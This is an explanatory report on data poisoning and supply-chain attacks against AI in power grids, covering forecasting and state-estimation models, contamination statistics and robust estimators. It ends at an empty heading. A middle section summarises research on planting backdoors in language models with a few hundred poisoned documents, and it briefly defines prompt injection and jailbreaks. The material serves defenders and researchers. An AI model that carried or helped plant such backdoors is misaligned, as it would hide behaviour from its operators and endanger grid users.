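# Data poisoning and supply-chain attacks on AI models used in critical infrastructure

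## How the energy sector uses AI and where its models come from

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's training data. A supply-chain attack on AI compromises something the model's owner gets from someone else, such as a dataset, a ready-made model, a software library or an update. In both cases the damage is done before the model is used, so an owner can unknowingly install a faulty model and run it for months. These attacks are a greater concern in critical infrastructure than elsewhere, because society cannot do without power, water, transport and similar systems. Electricity companies already use AI for tasks ranging from forecasting demand to answering staff questions, and some of these tasks lead to decisions about physical equipment.

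### How a grid works

Grids store very little of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its set value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). If it drops far enough, protective devices disconnect customers or generators to prevent equipment damage. Voltage also has to stay within limits. The Washington think tank CSIS warns in *AI for the Grid* that instability can lead to cascading failures and widespread blackouts. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, manages some 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

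Operators in a grid control room work from measurements of voltage, power flow and switch positions, which a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers from the field. SCADA also sends operators' commands back to the equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* lists the main kinds of software that run on top of SCADA: energy management systems for the high-voltage network, distribution management systems for local lines, outage management systems, and systems that coordinate small resources such as batteries and rooftop solar panels.

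All of this is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Utilities keep OT on separate networks from their office computers because a mistake or an intruder there can cut off a town's energy supply.

### What the models do

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, has produced the most detailed public catalogues of AI in American utilities. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes uses, products and deployments in transmission and distribution. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) rates each use by how ready the technology is and by how much harm a failure could do, from low to highest. The harm ratings are based on reasoning about each use rather than on a record of past failures.

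Forecasting is the most familiar use of AI in the energy sector. Load forecasts use past demand, weather predictions, the calendar and recent sensor readings to predict demand over the coming minutes, hours or days. Forecasts of wind and solar output work similarly. Schedulers use the results to decide which power stations to start and how much spare capacity to hold. Jones and colleagues rate the potential harm as moderate because people have several chances to correct a day-ahead forecast, and most errors raise costs rather than interrupt supply. That reasoning assumes that somebody notices the error in time, which is a safer assumption for random errors than for deliberate ones. Timing also matters because operators use forecasts of sharp demand peaks to set aside the reserves that help them avoid rolling blackouts.

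State estimation calculates the grid's voltages and flows from many imperfect measurements and a model of how the lines connect. Operators and other programs rely on the result, so an error can matter within minutes. The standard method solves equations and does not learn from past data, but AI can supplement it. Stewart and colleagues mention proposals to use generative models where measurements are missing, and the workbook includes AI-enhanced state estimation in a group of power-flow tools that it rates as ready for use and high in consequence.

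Dispatch means setting the output of each generator or battery, based on forecasts, the estimated state of the grid, costs and line limits. Conventional optimisation software still handles most dispatch. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate its answers much faster, and have studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns control actions by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In some designs, a network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. Commercial systems already use AI to coordinate solar panels, batteries and car chargers. Jones and colleagues rate these systems as high in consequence because a control error can spread across several local lines. They reserve the highest rating for AI that would change protection settings by itself within milliseconds or seconds, too fast for an operator to step in. They class such control as a future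 technology.

Predictive maintenance is a slower and safer use of AI. A model uses sensor readings, inspection records and failure histories to produce a health score or a probability of failure, which an engineer reviews before planning work over weeks or months. A wrong prediction usually means a needless repair or a missed chance to make a useful one, and routine inspections continue regardless. Entergy Louisiana, for example, uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure. Stewart and colleagues cite a reported total of 536 prevented outages, though prevented outages are hard to count.

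The consequences of errors vary more widely in anomaly detection. A detector monitors data such as grid measurements, camera images or network traffic, and raises an alert when the data depart from the normal pattern. An operator or security analyst then decides what to do. A missed cyber intrusion delays the response, but other layers of defence remain. Wildfire detection leaves less room for error, because a missed ignition near a power line can kill people, and a false alarm can lead a utility to cut power to a whole district, including residents whose health depends on it.

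Language-model assistants take a question, often with passages from company documents, and return text. Southern California Edison has one called Orca, which helps engineers in its network operations centre query device information and telecom manuals. The operator of most of California's grid is piloting another, OATI Genie, which picks out the important points in outage reports and links them with other grid data. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, has a chatbot that handles 44% of customer enquiries. A wrong answer about a bill can be corrected later, but an engineer handling an incident may act on bad technical advice immediately.

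### How much of this is in service

Adoption figures vary widely, partly because "using AI" can mean a finished product in the control room or a trial in one department. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, 54% for grid development, and 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* puts the figure for forecasting at 62% of utilities. The two surveys asked different groups, which may explain some of the gap. Grid operators told the International Energy Agency that they preferred software in an advisory role, and they have more reason for caution than a retailer that forecasts demand to buy power. The Idaho "ready now" label, which refers to products in wide use, does not prove that most control rooms depend on them.

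The newest survey of American companies is Deloitte's, from April 2026, which covered executives from 60 investor-owned utilities. T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments* reports that all respondents were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI, and 38% agentic AI (systems that act by themselves). The most mature uses were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. These percentages combine pilots and deployments, so they are an upper limit on the share of respondents with each type of AI in service.

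S&P Global found what looks like the reverse order, with 35% of energy and utility companies describing generative AI as fully integrated across the organisation and 23% saying the same of pattern recognition. The most likely explanation is that every department can use a writing assistant, while only a few can use a fault detector.

ERCOT lists just two machine-learning tools in current use. One forecasts the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. Its separate list of potential uses is longer. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, planned to pilot a tool for studying new generator connections, starting in the winter of 2025–2026. Those studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to cut the time by up to 80%.

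Some 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, technology companies and grid operators met in late 2025 to discuss moving AI from pilots to wider use. According to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, they named data scattered across old systems and vendor platforms as one of the biggest obstacles and said the model itself seldom was. Their report distinguishes AI for office productivity from AI for operations, which calls for more caution.

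Buyers also have trouble finding out whether and how a product uses AI. Idaho National Laboratory has sorted grid software by whether AI is absent, planned, connected from outside or built in. It relied on vendors' public claims, which it has not tested, and warns that marketing material may overstate what a product can do. Regulators have begun to look into the matter too. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported that New York was auditing its utilities' use of AI and saw a risk in "growing dependency" on it.

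The evidence indicates that energy companies routinely use AI to monitor equipment and handle text, and that some use it for forecasting, though the share is uncertain. AI that controls the high-voltage grid without human involvement is still only planned.

### Where the models sit

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue Model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in six other countries, places AI applications at these levels.

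| Purdue level | What is there | Typical place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that act on equipment | Source of data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small ready-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including databases of past measurements | Maintenance prediction and advice to operators |
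| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, AI agents, and analysis of data exported from OT |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and language models at levels 4 and 5. So for most utilities, the model that most directly influences the grid is a forecaster or detector rather than a chatbot.

The division is only a tendency, and it is weakening. California's outage assistant is a language-based tool for people who run a grid. The meter maker Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that AI models can run at the customer's meter.

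Network separation can block unwanted traffic, but it does not verify that a model the utility chooses to install is sound. Data may move from the equipment to an office network or a cloud service, where someone trains a model on it, and the finished model may then be brought back to the equipment's network.

### The life of a forecasting model

Suppose a utility wants to predict tomorrow's hourly demand. It first collects several years of records. Some come from its own meters and SCADA system, but a weather company supplies the temperatures, a manufacturer wrote the meters' software, and a contractor may store or clean the data. Jones and colleagues treat data that is less than 80% complete, or whose accuracy nobody has checked, as a warning sign.

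Training comes next. A very simple model for summer afternoons might be

ŷ = w₀ + w₁T + w₂d

where ŷ is the forecast demand, T the predicted temperature and d the demand at the same hour a week earlier. The numbers w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the model's parameters. A training program goes through the past records and chooses the parameters that make the squared differences between forecast and actual demand add up to the smallest total. A neural network may have millions of parameters and a more complicated formula, but the principle is the same: the records determine the parameters, and the parameters determine every later forecast. Outsiders contribute here as well, through the software libraries that do the calculation and often through the rented computers on which it runs.

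Many utilities skip this step and buy their models. Stewart and colleagues distinguish four routes: building a model, buying a model, buying a tool that has models inside it, and installing a device that contains one. Large utilities have the staff to build models and to test several products side by side. Smaller ones usually buy, and often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change anything. Transfer learning falls between building and buying. The utility takes a model someone else trained and retrains its final layers for the new task. The utility's own data then shapes only part of the model, and the rest comes from training the utility did not see.

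Even models that utilities build themselves include components from outside suppliers. Jones and colleagues describe a utility that decided to build its own outage-planning tool. Its staff found the necessary data spread over several systems in inconsistent formats, and learned that company agreements did not cover the ChatGPT-based design they had in mind. They then built the tool on Microsoft's Azure AI services. Utilities can also become suppliers. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, developed a private language-model platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives.

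Before deployment, the developer tests the model on records held back from training. This catches many ordinary faults, but it can miss a defect that the held-back records share with the training data, because a model that has learned the defect will still match those records. Once the model passes, the utility or an integrator connects it to live data, on the utility's own machines, in a cloud service or on a device in the field.

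The model's accuracy then declines as conditions move away from those in its training data, which engineers call drift. Grid conditions are changing quickly because a data centre's demand depends on how much computing its customers do and hardly follows the weather or the time of day. Utilities therefore retrain their models, on a schedule or when performance drops, and vendors send updates. Each retraining brings in new data and perhaps new software, so a check at purchase covers only the first version. Jones and colleagues ask utilities to decide in advance how often they will retrain and what tests an update must pass.

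The data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services on which this whole cycle depends make up the model supply chain.

### Names for the attacks

Several attacks on these models have similar names. They are easiest to tell apart by when they happen and what the attacker changes.

Data poisoning changes the data a model learns from. In model poisoning, an attacker alters the model's parameters, either directly or through the updates that participants send when several organisations train one model together. Both can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because their data may not contain that feature.

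In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a finished model unchanged and manipulates its input so that it makes errors. False data injection means falsifying the measurements that a grid operator's software receives during operation. That software need not contain any AI, and much of the research on false data injection concerns conventional state estimation.

The remaining two terms apply to language models. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A document the assistant retrieves could contain such text without the user's knowledge. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

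### The Department of Energy's assessment and what came after

The US government took an early look at these risks in a summary report that the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced on 29 April 2024. The department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) wrote it. As ExecutiveGov reported, CESER discussed four categories of risk:

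- unintentional failure modes of AI, where a model goes wrong without an attacker;
- adversarial attacks against AI;
- hostile applications of AI, where an attacker uses AI as a tool;
- compromise of the AI software supply chain.

Data poisoning belongs in the adversarial attack category and a tampered product belongs in the supply-chain category, but poisoned data from a supplier would belong in both. CESER promised to talk further with energy companies, do more work on the risks, and review how much energy-sector data is publicly available.

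Assessments of this kind commonly did not fully address how likely each risk was to occur. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the template for agencies' AI risk assessments still had this gap after it was revised in August 2024, ahead of the next assessments due in January 2025. A list of risks without likelihoods gives a utility little help in deciding which risk to spend money on.

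CESER has since moved from listing risks to building and testing tools, under its AI-FORTS programme. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out three pillars: defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI for defence, and securing the AI that energy companies themselves operate. Corrupted models fall under the third. The supply chain no longer has its own category, as it did in 2024, but the Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan* for 2026 to 2030 includes better tools for supply-chain testing among the programme's aims.

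The Mjölnir testbed, which CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in April 2026, is probably the most useful product so far for a utility that wants to check a model. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities and vendors can upload a model, run adversarial tests on it, and compare its robustness with that of other models. A buyer could then compare the vendor's claims with test results.

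Most of the newer projects use AI as a defensive tool. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* announced four projects under AI-FORTS. Three of them develop AI that detects, explains or responds to attacks on the grid. The fourth, STAISYS, puts AI into emulated energy systems and measures how it performs under simulated attack. An earlier Sandia project, C2E2, uses language models to find the source of cyber threats. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) reports that it does this with 95% accuracy. The project's next phase will address hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Hallucination could lead C2E2 to miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

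The administration's 2027 budget proposal would continue AI-FORTS and shift CESER's work toward AI, but would cut the office's funding by 16%, MeriTalk reported.

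## How corrupted training data changes a model

To train the demand forecaster described earlier, a program chooses the parameters w that minimise its average squared error over past records:

J(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where n is the number of records, yᵢ is the demand in record i, and ŷᵢ is what the model would have forecast for it. The formula treats every record as true. If some are false, the best-fitting parameters are a compromise between the true records and the false ones.

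The formula squares the errors, so records far from the rest count disproportionately. One record 100 megawatts (MW) off adds as much to the total as a hundred records each 10 MW off.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that forecasts the same number, c, every time, because the value of c that minimises J is the average of the records. Corrupted records shift that average, and they can shift the parameters of more elaborate forecasters that minimise squared error in the same way. In the three-parameter forecaster, a meter that read too high on hot days would push up w₁, the parameter for temperature, and the model would then forecast too much demand in hot weather.

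### A share of false records

Statisticians describe bad data with a contamination model, in which a share ε (epsilon) of the records comes from a different source than the rest. The idea goes back to 1964 and a paper by Peter Huber, reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. It is still the standard approach, according to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025). In the notation of Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the records follow the distribution

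P = (1 − ε)X + εN

where X is the distribution of genuine records and N that of the false ones. If genuine records average μ and false ones average ν, the whole set averages

(1 − ε)μ + εν = μ + ε(ν − μ)

so the error is the share of false records multiplied by their average distance from the truth.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 load records that should average 1,000 MW, but 20 of them (2%) are 50% too high. If those 20 come from typical hours, they average 1,500 MW instead of 1,000 MW, which raises the overall average by 0.02 × 500 MW = 10 MW, or 1%.

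More data does not reduce this error if the share of false records stays the same. If genuine readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 200 MW, the random error in their average is about 6 MW with 1,000 records and 0.6 MW with 100,000, but the error from contamination is 10 MW in both cases. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that this limit applies to every method. Even for normally distributed data, some forms of contamination will leave any estimator with an error roughly proportional to ε, the share of false records, however many records it has.

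Adding clean records reduces the effect of a fixed number of false ones, because the false records become a smaller share of the data. Twenty false records among 10,000 would raise the average by only 0.1%.

Theory written for accidental errors can underestimate the harm from deliberate ones. Statisticians often assume that contamination is symmetric, with readings as likely to be too high as too low, so that the errors partly cancel. An attacker has no reason to make errors that cancel. In Huber's model, the false records are also independent of the genuine ones, whereas Diakonikolas and Kane consider a stronger adversary, who can inspect the data and replace up to a share ε of it.

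A single extreme value can move an average any distance. Simple range checks limit the damage, since a utility would notice a town that seemed to use more power than its lines can carry. Those checks become less reliable when each record has many variables, because false records can then shift the average considerably without any single record looking odd. Robust estimators, such as the median, limit the influence of bad records by design.

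### What an operator would notice

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model overall from poisoning that affects particular cases and from backdoors. A utility's ordinary accuracy checks are good at finding only overall degradation.

A forecasting model with general degradation becomes less accurate at all hours and in all seasons. Its typical error might rise from 3% to 6%, which staff would notice and the monthly accuracy report would confirm. NIST considers this kind of degradation usually detectable through standard performance measures, but prefers that developers prevent it during training. Detection also requires test records that do not share the corruption.

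When poisoning biases particular cases, the model works well most of the time and errs repeatedly in one kind of situation, perhaps at a single substation or on public holidays. An operator would probably take this for an ordinary weakness of the model. The average hides it almost completely. A year has 8,760 hours. If a forecaster is off by 3% in most of them and by 20% in 40 holiday hours, its average error for the year is

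(8,720 × 3% + 40 × 20%) ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3.08%

Nobody would investigate a rise from 3% to 3.08%. Reporting accuracy separately by season, type of day and location would take little effort and would reveal the problem, at least for the categories someone thought to include. NIST regards this form of poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor can leave a model's average test score unchanged because the test records don't contain the feature that activates it. The operator sees the model work normally for months, give a badly wrong answer, and then work normally again. Unless the system saved the input that led to the wrong answer, staff may be unable to reproduce the failure and may mistake it for a glitch.

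A good average score is thus strong evidence against general degradation and weak evidence against anything else. Searching for backdoors takes special tests.

### How long the error lasts

Corrupted training data changes a model's parameters, so the resulting errors remain until the owner replaces the model or retrains it on clean data. Deleting the false records from the database does not correct a model that has already learned from them. By contrast, when someone falsifies the live input to a sound model, the errors end once the input is accurate again.

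Retraining may not remove the error either. If a utility retrains a forecasting model every month on the latest two years of data, one week of false readings makes up about 1% of that data and will be included in about two dozen retrainings unless somebody finds it. Starting from fresh parameters and clean data removes the old error, but if engineers continue from the existing parameters, it may fade only gradually.

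Frequent retraining creates more chances to repair a model, but also more chances to corrupt it. A model retrained weekly can recover within a week of its data being cleaned, while one retrained yearly may stay wrong for a year. But the weekly model also takes in new data 52 times a year. NIST gives an example from industrial control systems, where engineers often retrain attack detectors on operating data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who can influence that data may be able to corrupt the detector. *WAPP* (2026), a study of website firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, describes the same problem, since an attacker can target that traffic.

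Whether a utility checks new data each time it retrains a model probably matters more than how often it retrains. *AI Data Security*, the main government guidance on the subject, takes the same position. The US National Security Agency published it in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for readers including owners of critical infrastructure. It calls for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and for such data to meet the same security standards as the original training data.

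### Telling poisoning from faults and drift

A badly calibrated sensor that reads 50% too high does the same damage as an attacker who raises the same readings by 50%, because the reason for the error doesn't affect the calculation. With drift, the records are accurate but conditions have changed. All three problems can look alike on a chart of forecast errors.

NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones suggest an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results. This is useful as a first indication but would misclassify many cases. One of NSA's own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be an abrupt change. A sensor can fail overnight or lose its calibration over years. Deliberate corruption can also build up slowly, and a backdoor may cause no visible change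 until it activates.

It is more informative to check whether the records are true, using a second source such as another meter on the same line.

| Cause | Are the records true? | Does retraining on the newest data help? | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Yes | Usually | Independent measurements agree with the records |
| Sensor fault | No | Not until someone repairs the sensor and removes its bad readings | Inspection or recalibration of the device |
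| Poisoning | No | Not until someone removes the false records and closes the way in | Stored data differs from the original, or logs show an unexplained change |

A sensor that an attacker has tampered with would fit two rows, so a device fault does not rule out an attack. It makes sense to remove the false records first and determine intent afterwards.

Much of NSA's advice is about keeping the evidence that such an investigation needs. Owners should record where each dataset came from and every step it went through. They should store cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the data, and whoever revises a dataset should digitally sign the new version. NSA also recommends a database in which users can add entries but cannot overwrite old ones. These measures protect data from the moment of signing but cannot show that a meter's original reading was correct,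 so NSA also advises searching for anomalous records before each round of training.

NSA suggests that buyers of outside data and models require a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier could sign it in good faith and still deliver a poisoned model. For the huge text collections behind language models, NSA considers precise filtering instructions impractical for now and describes filtering as a best effort.

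### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, much of it from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of this text. That would have made the largest models very hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the larger models learned from much more clean text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to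 create a simple, low-stakes backdoor. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but did not work reliably in any with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was no weaker in the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was some twenty times smaller. Charts published by Anthropic put the effect in the smallest model at about half the level in the others by the end of training, so "near-constant" describes the number of documents needed better than "constant" does.

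The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success, and the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones. In separate experiments on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied, but the researchers had only three cases and drew no conclusion about why.

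These results cast doubt on NSA's suggestion to add clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples when those are few. There were only 250 poisoned documents, yet a twentyfold increase in clean text did not protect the larger models. Adding clean data reduces the effect of poisoned values on an average, and probably on a simple forecaster, but it is not a reliable way to keep a backdoor out of a language model.

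The study tested only a narrow set of behaviours, on models that are small by current standards. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to implant. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant, or show that an outsider could get the documents into a real developer's dataset. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was always access to the data rather than the number of documents. It also thinks that defenders have some advantage, because they can inspect the dataset and the trained model after the attacker has committed to an approach.

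Later work supports the main finding but not the specific figure of 250 documents. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but it never took hold with fewer than 750 examples and became common only from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor from the first stage of training could survive clean later stages without lowering benchmark scores. However, in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on just 1.4% of test prompts. The number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and the kind of training, so developers cannot treat 250 documents as a safety threshold.

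### Why grid models are different

The 2025 study's results with 250 documents do not show that 250 false meter readings can plant a backdoor in a load forecaster. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a load record may be a single number with a timestamp. Anyone can publish text on the web, but a utility's load records come from its own meters and a limited number of suppliers. Measurements must also be physically consistent, so the utility can check recorded demand against the output of its power stations. Web text allows no comparable check.

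Models of different sizes also learn differently from false records. In a forecaster with three parameters, a small group of false records can only shift the three numbers that produce every forecast, so their effect depends on their share of the data. A network with billions of parameters can learn a rare pattern with almost no change to its ordinary behaviour.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for this difference. It compares a linear model with a very simple network that learns its own features, meaning that it works out from the data which combinations of inputs matter. As the poisoned share of the training data shrinks, a backdoor becomes harder to plant in both, but the difficulty rises much faster in the linear model. Experiments on standard image collections agreed with the theory. Seddik and Seddik warn that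 a security audit based on linear models can underestimate the risk in neural networks.

The analysis concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so it provides no threshold for a forecasting model. But it gives utilities a reason to ask what kind of model they have. A plain regression is likely to respond to false records much as an average does. A deep network trained on the same data might not, so a small share of false records may not have a correspondingly small effect.

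The language-model results are more directly relevant to the assistants that utilities use for manuals and outage reports. Someone else trained the underlying model, largely on web text that the utility has no practical way to inspect.

### How much research there is on grid models

Researchers have studied poisoning in grid models less than evasion, according to *Data Poisoning*, a review by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) from the University of Texas at Austin and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They attribute the gap to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption is reasonable when a utility trains a model centrally, on its own records and behind its own defences, but less so when many participants train a model together or when the model needs frequent updates to keep up with renewable generation and extreme weather. Agah and colleagues expect both situations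 to become more common on the grid. They also found that papers on poisoning were less likely than papers on evasion to propose a new defence.

The review is narrative and does not systematically count the literature. It discusses nine studies of evasion and eight of poisoning, which does not show a large gap in numbers. Its argument about coverage is stronger. The poisoning studies deal with load forecasting, energy pricing, power-plant output, electricity theft and a few other applications, and according to the review, many more variations remain to be explored for poisoning than for evasion.

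There is some sign that the imbalance persists, though it comes from one benchmark, which is thin evidence about a whole field. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (August 2026) compares models that detect attacks on the grid. It tests evasion by attackers with several levels of knowledge about the model, but its only poisoning test randomly changes 5, 10 or 20% of the training labels, which mark examples as normal or as attacks. Such random errors resemble careless record-keeping more than a deliberate attack.

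## State estimation and the detection of bad measurements

The first papers on power grid state estimation appeared in 1970, and a standard treatment of bad readings followed in 1975. Control rooms still use these methods. Engineers can use the theory behind them to work out exactly how much false data a calculation can tolerate, which AI researchers mostly determine by experiment.

### The measurement model

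A grid operator needs to know the voltage at every bus, which is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, which is the timing of its wave relative to the wave at a chosen reference bus. Software can calculate the power flow on every line from these values. A grid with n buses has 2n − 1 unknowns, because the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition.

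The measurements z depend on the unknown state x as follows:

z = h(x) + e

Here h stands for the physical equations that give the reading each meter should show if the state is x, and e for the measurement errors. Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *JuliaGrid*, an open-source program for state estimation. The software first uses circuit-breaker positions to work out which lines are connected. Next it checks whether the measurements are sufficient to determine every voltage, and fills any gaps with assumed values called pseudo-measurements. Then it estimates the state and looks for bad data.

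Finding errors requires more measurements than unknowns. The largest grid used to test JuliaGrid had 70,000 buses and 577,242 measurements, about four for each unknown. Where only one measurement bears on a quantity, the estimate will match that measurement whether it is right or wrong.

Weighted least squares is the standard way to estimate the state. It chooses the x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

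where σᵢ is the typical error of meter i. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) is the meter's residual, and dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is the state that makes the readings most probable.

The equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so the software starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. Sometimes it stops at a wrong answer. *Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited* (Rytir, Wodecki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two buses and four perfect measurements. The true voltage at the second bus is 0.829 of its nominal value, but the calculation can settle at 0.345 instead. The simplified DC model avoids this problem by using linear equations. It ignores losses and treats all voltage magnitudes as equal, which makes it fast but approximate.

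### Residual tests

Suppose five meters, each with a typical error of 1 MW, measure the same power flow and read 100, 101, 99, 100 and 150 MW. Least squares gives the average of the readings, 110 MW, which is far from every one of them. The residuals are −10, −9, −11, −10 and +40 MW.

A chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by σᵢ². Random errors alone would push the total above 9.5 only one time in twenty. Here it is 2,002, so something is clearly wrong, but the total does not show which meter is faulty.

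For that, software uses the largest normalised residual test. It divides each residual by the spread it would have if all errors were ordinary:

rᵢᴺ = |rᵢ| / √Cᵢᵢ

where Cᵢᵢ is the variance of residual i. In the example Cᵢᵢ is 0.8, so the reading of 150 has a normalised residual of about 45 and the other four have values between 10 and 12. A common threshold is 3, and all five readings exceed it, because the bad reading has dragged the estimate away from the good ones. The software therefore removes only the worst reading and estimates again. The remaining four average 100 MW, their largest normalised residual is about 1.2, and the search ends.

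Finding the largest normalised residual takes little computing time, even on a huge grid. Cosovic and colleagues did it in 1.17 seconds for 577,242 measurements. But the software has to repeat the estimate each time it removes a measurement, and the method works best when bad readings are few and unrelated. Several bad readings together can hide one another or give a good reading the largest residual.

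### Robust estimators and the breakdown point

Robust estimators make this repeated removal unnecessary. Least absolute value estimation minimises

Σ |zᵢ − hᵢ(x)| / σᵢ

so a residual of 40 counts forty times as much as a residual of 1, whereas under least squares it counts 1,600 times as much. For repeated readings from equally accurate meters, the result is the median, which in the example is 100 MW.

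Huber-type estimators combine the two approaches. They apply this penalty to each residual r:

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k
ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k

The estimator treats small residuals as least squares does and large ones as least absolute value does. With k set to 2 MW, the five readings give an estimate of 100.5 MW, because the reading of 150 MW affects the estimate no more than a reading 2 MW above the estimate would.

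The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimator's result arbitrarily far off. A single bad reading is enough to do this to least squares. The median and the Huber estimate withstand two bad readings out of five, but not three.

| Method | Result for 100, 101, 99, 100, 150 | Result for 100, 101, 150, 150, 150 | Bad readings needed to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
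| Least squares | 110 | 130.2 | 1 of 5 |
| Least absolute value (median) | 100 | 150 | 3 of 5 |
| Huber, k = 2 | 100.5 | 148.7 | 3 of 5 |

Residual tests fail in the second case too. The least-squares estimate is 130.2 MW, and the largest residual belongs to the accurate reading of 100. The software removes that reading and then the 101, which leaves three identical false readings. An engineer cannot tell from the five readings alone which group is right and would need outside information, such as the capacity of the line.

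With many readings of one quantity, the breakdown point of the median approaches 50%, which is the best that any reasonable estimator can achieve. Estimates for a whole grid can fail with a much smaller share of bad readings. Each voltage affects mainly the meters near it, so a few bad readings in one area can outnumber the good ones there even if 99% of the grid's meters are accurate. Some measurements also have an unusually strong influence on the solution, and least absolute value estimation may fit one of these even when it is wrong. A utility therefore learns little from a single breakdown figure for its entire network, and should look at how many independent measurements support each part.

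Robust estimators are somewhat less accurate than the average when the data are good. If errors are normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more readings than the average to reach the same precision. A Huber estimator with k set to 1.345σ needs only about 5% more, a small increase in exchange for protection against gross errors.

Least absolute value estimation takes more computing time than least squares because it needs a general optimisation solver, while least squares only solves a set of linear equations at each step. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, timed such a solver at 13 milliseconds on a 9-bus grid and 3.6 seconds on one with 1,354 buses.

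### How much robustness gains in tests

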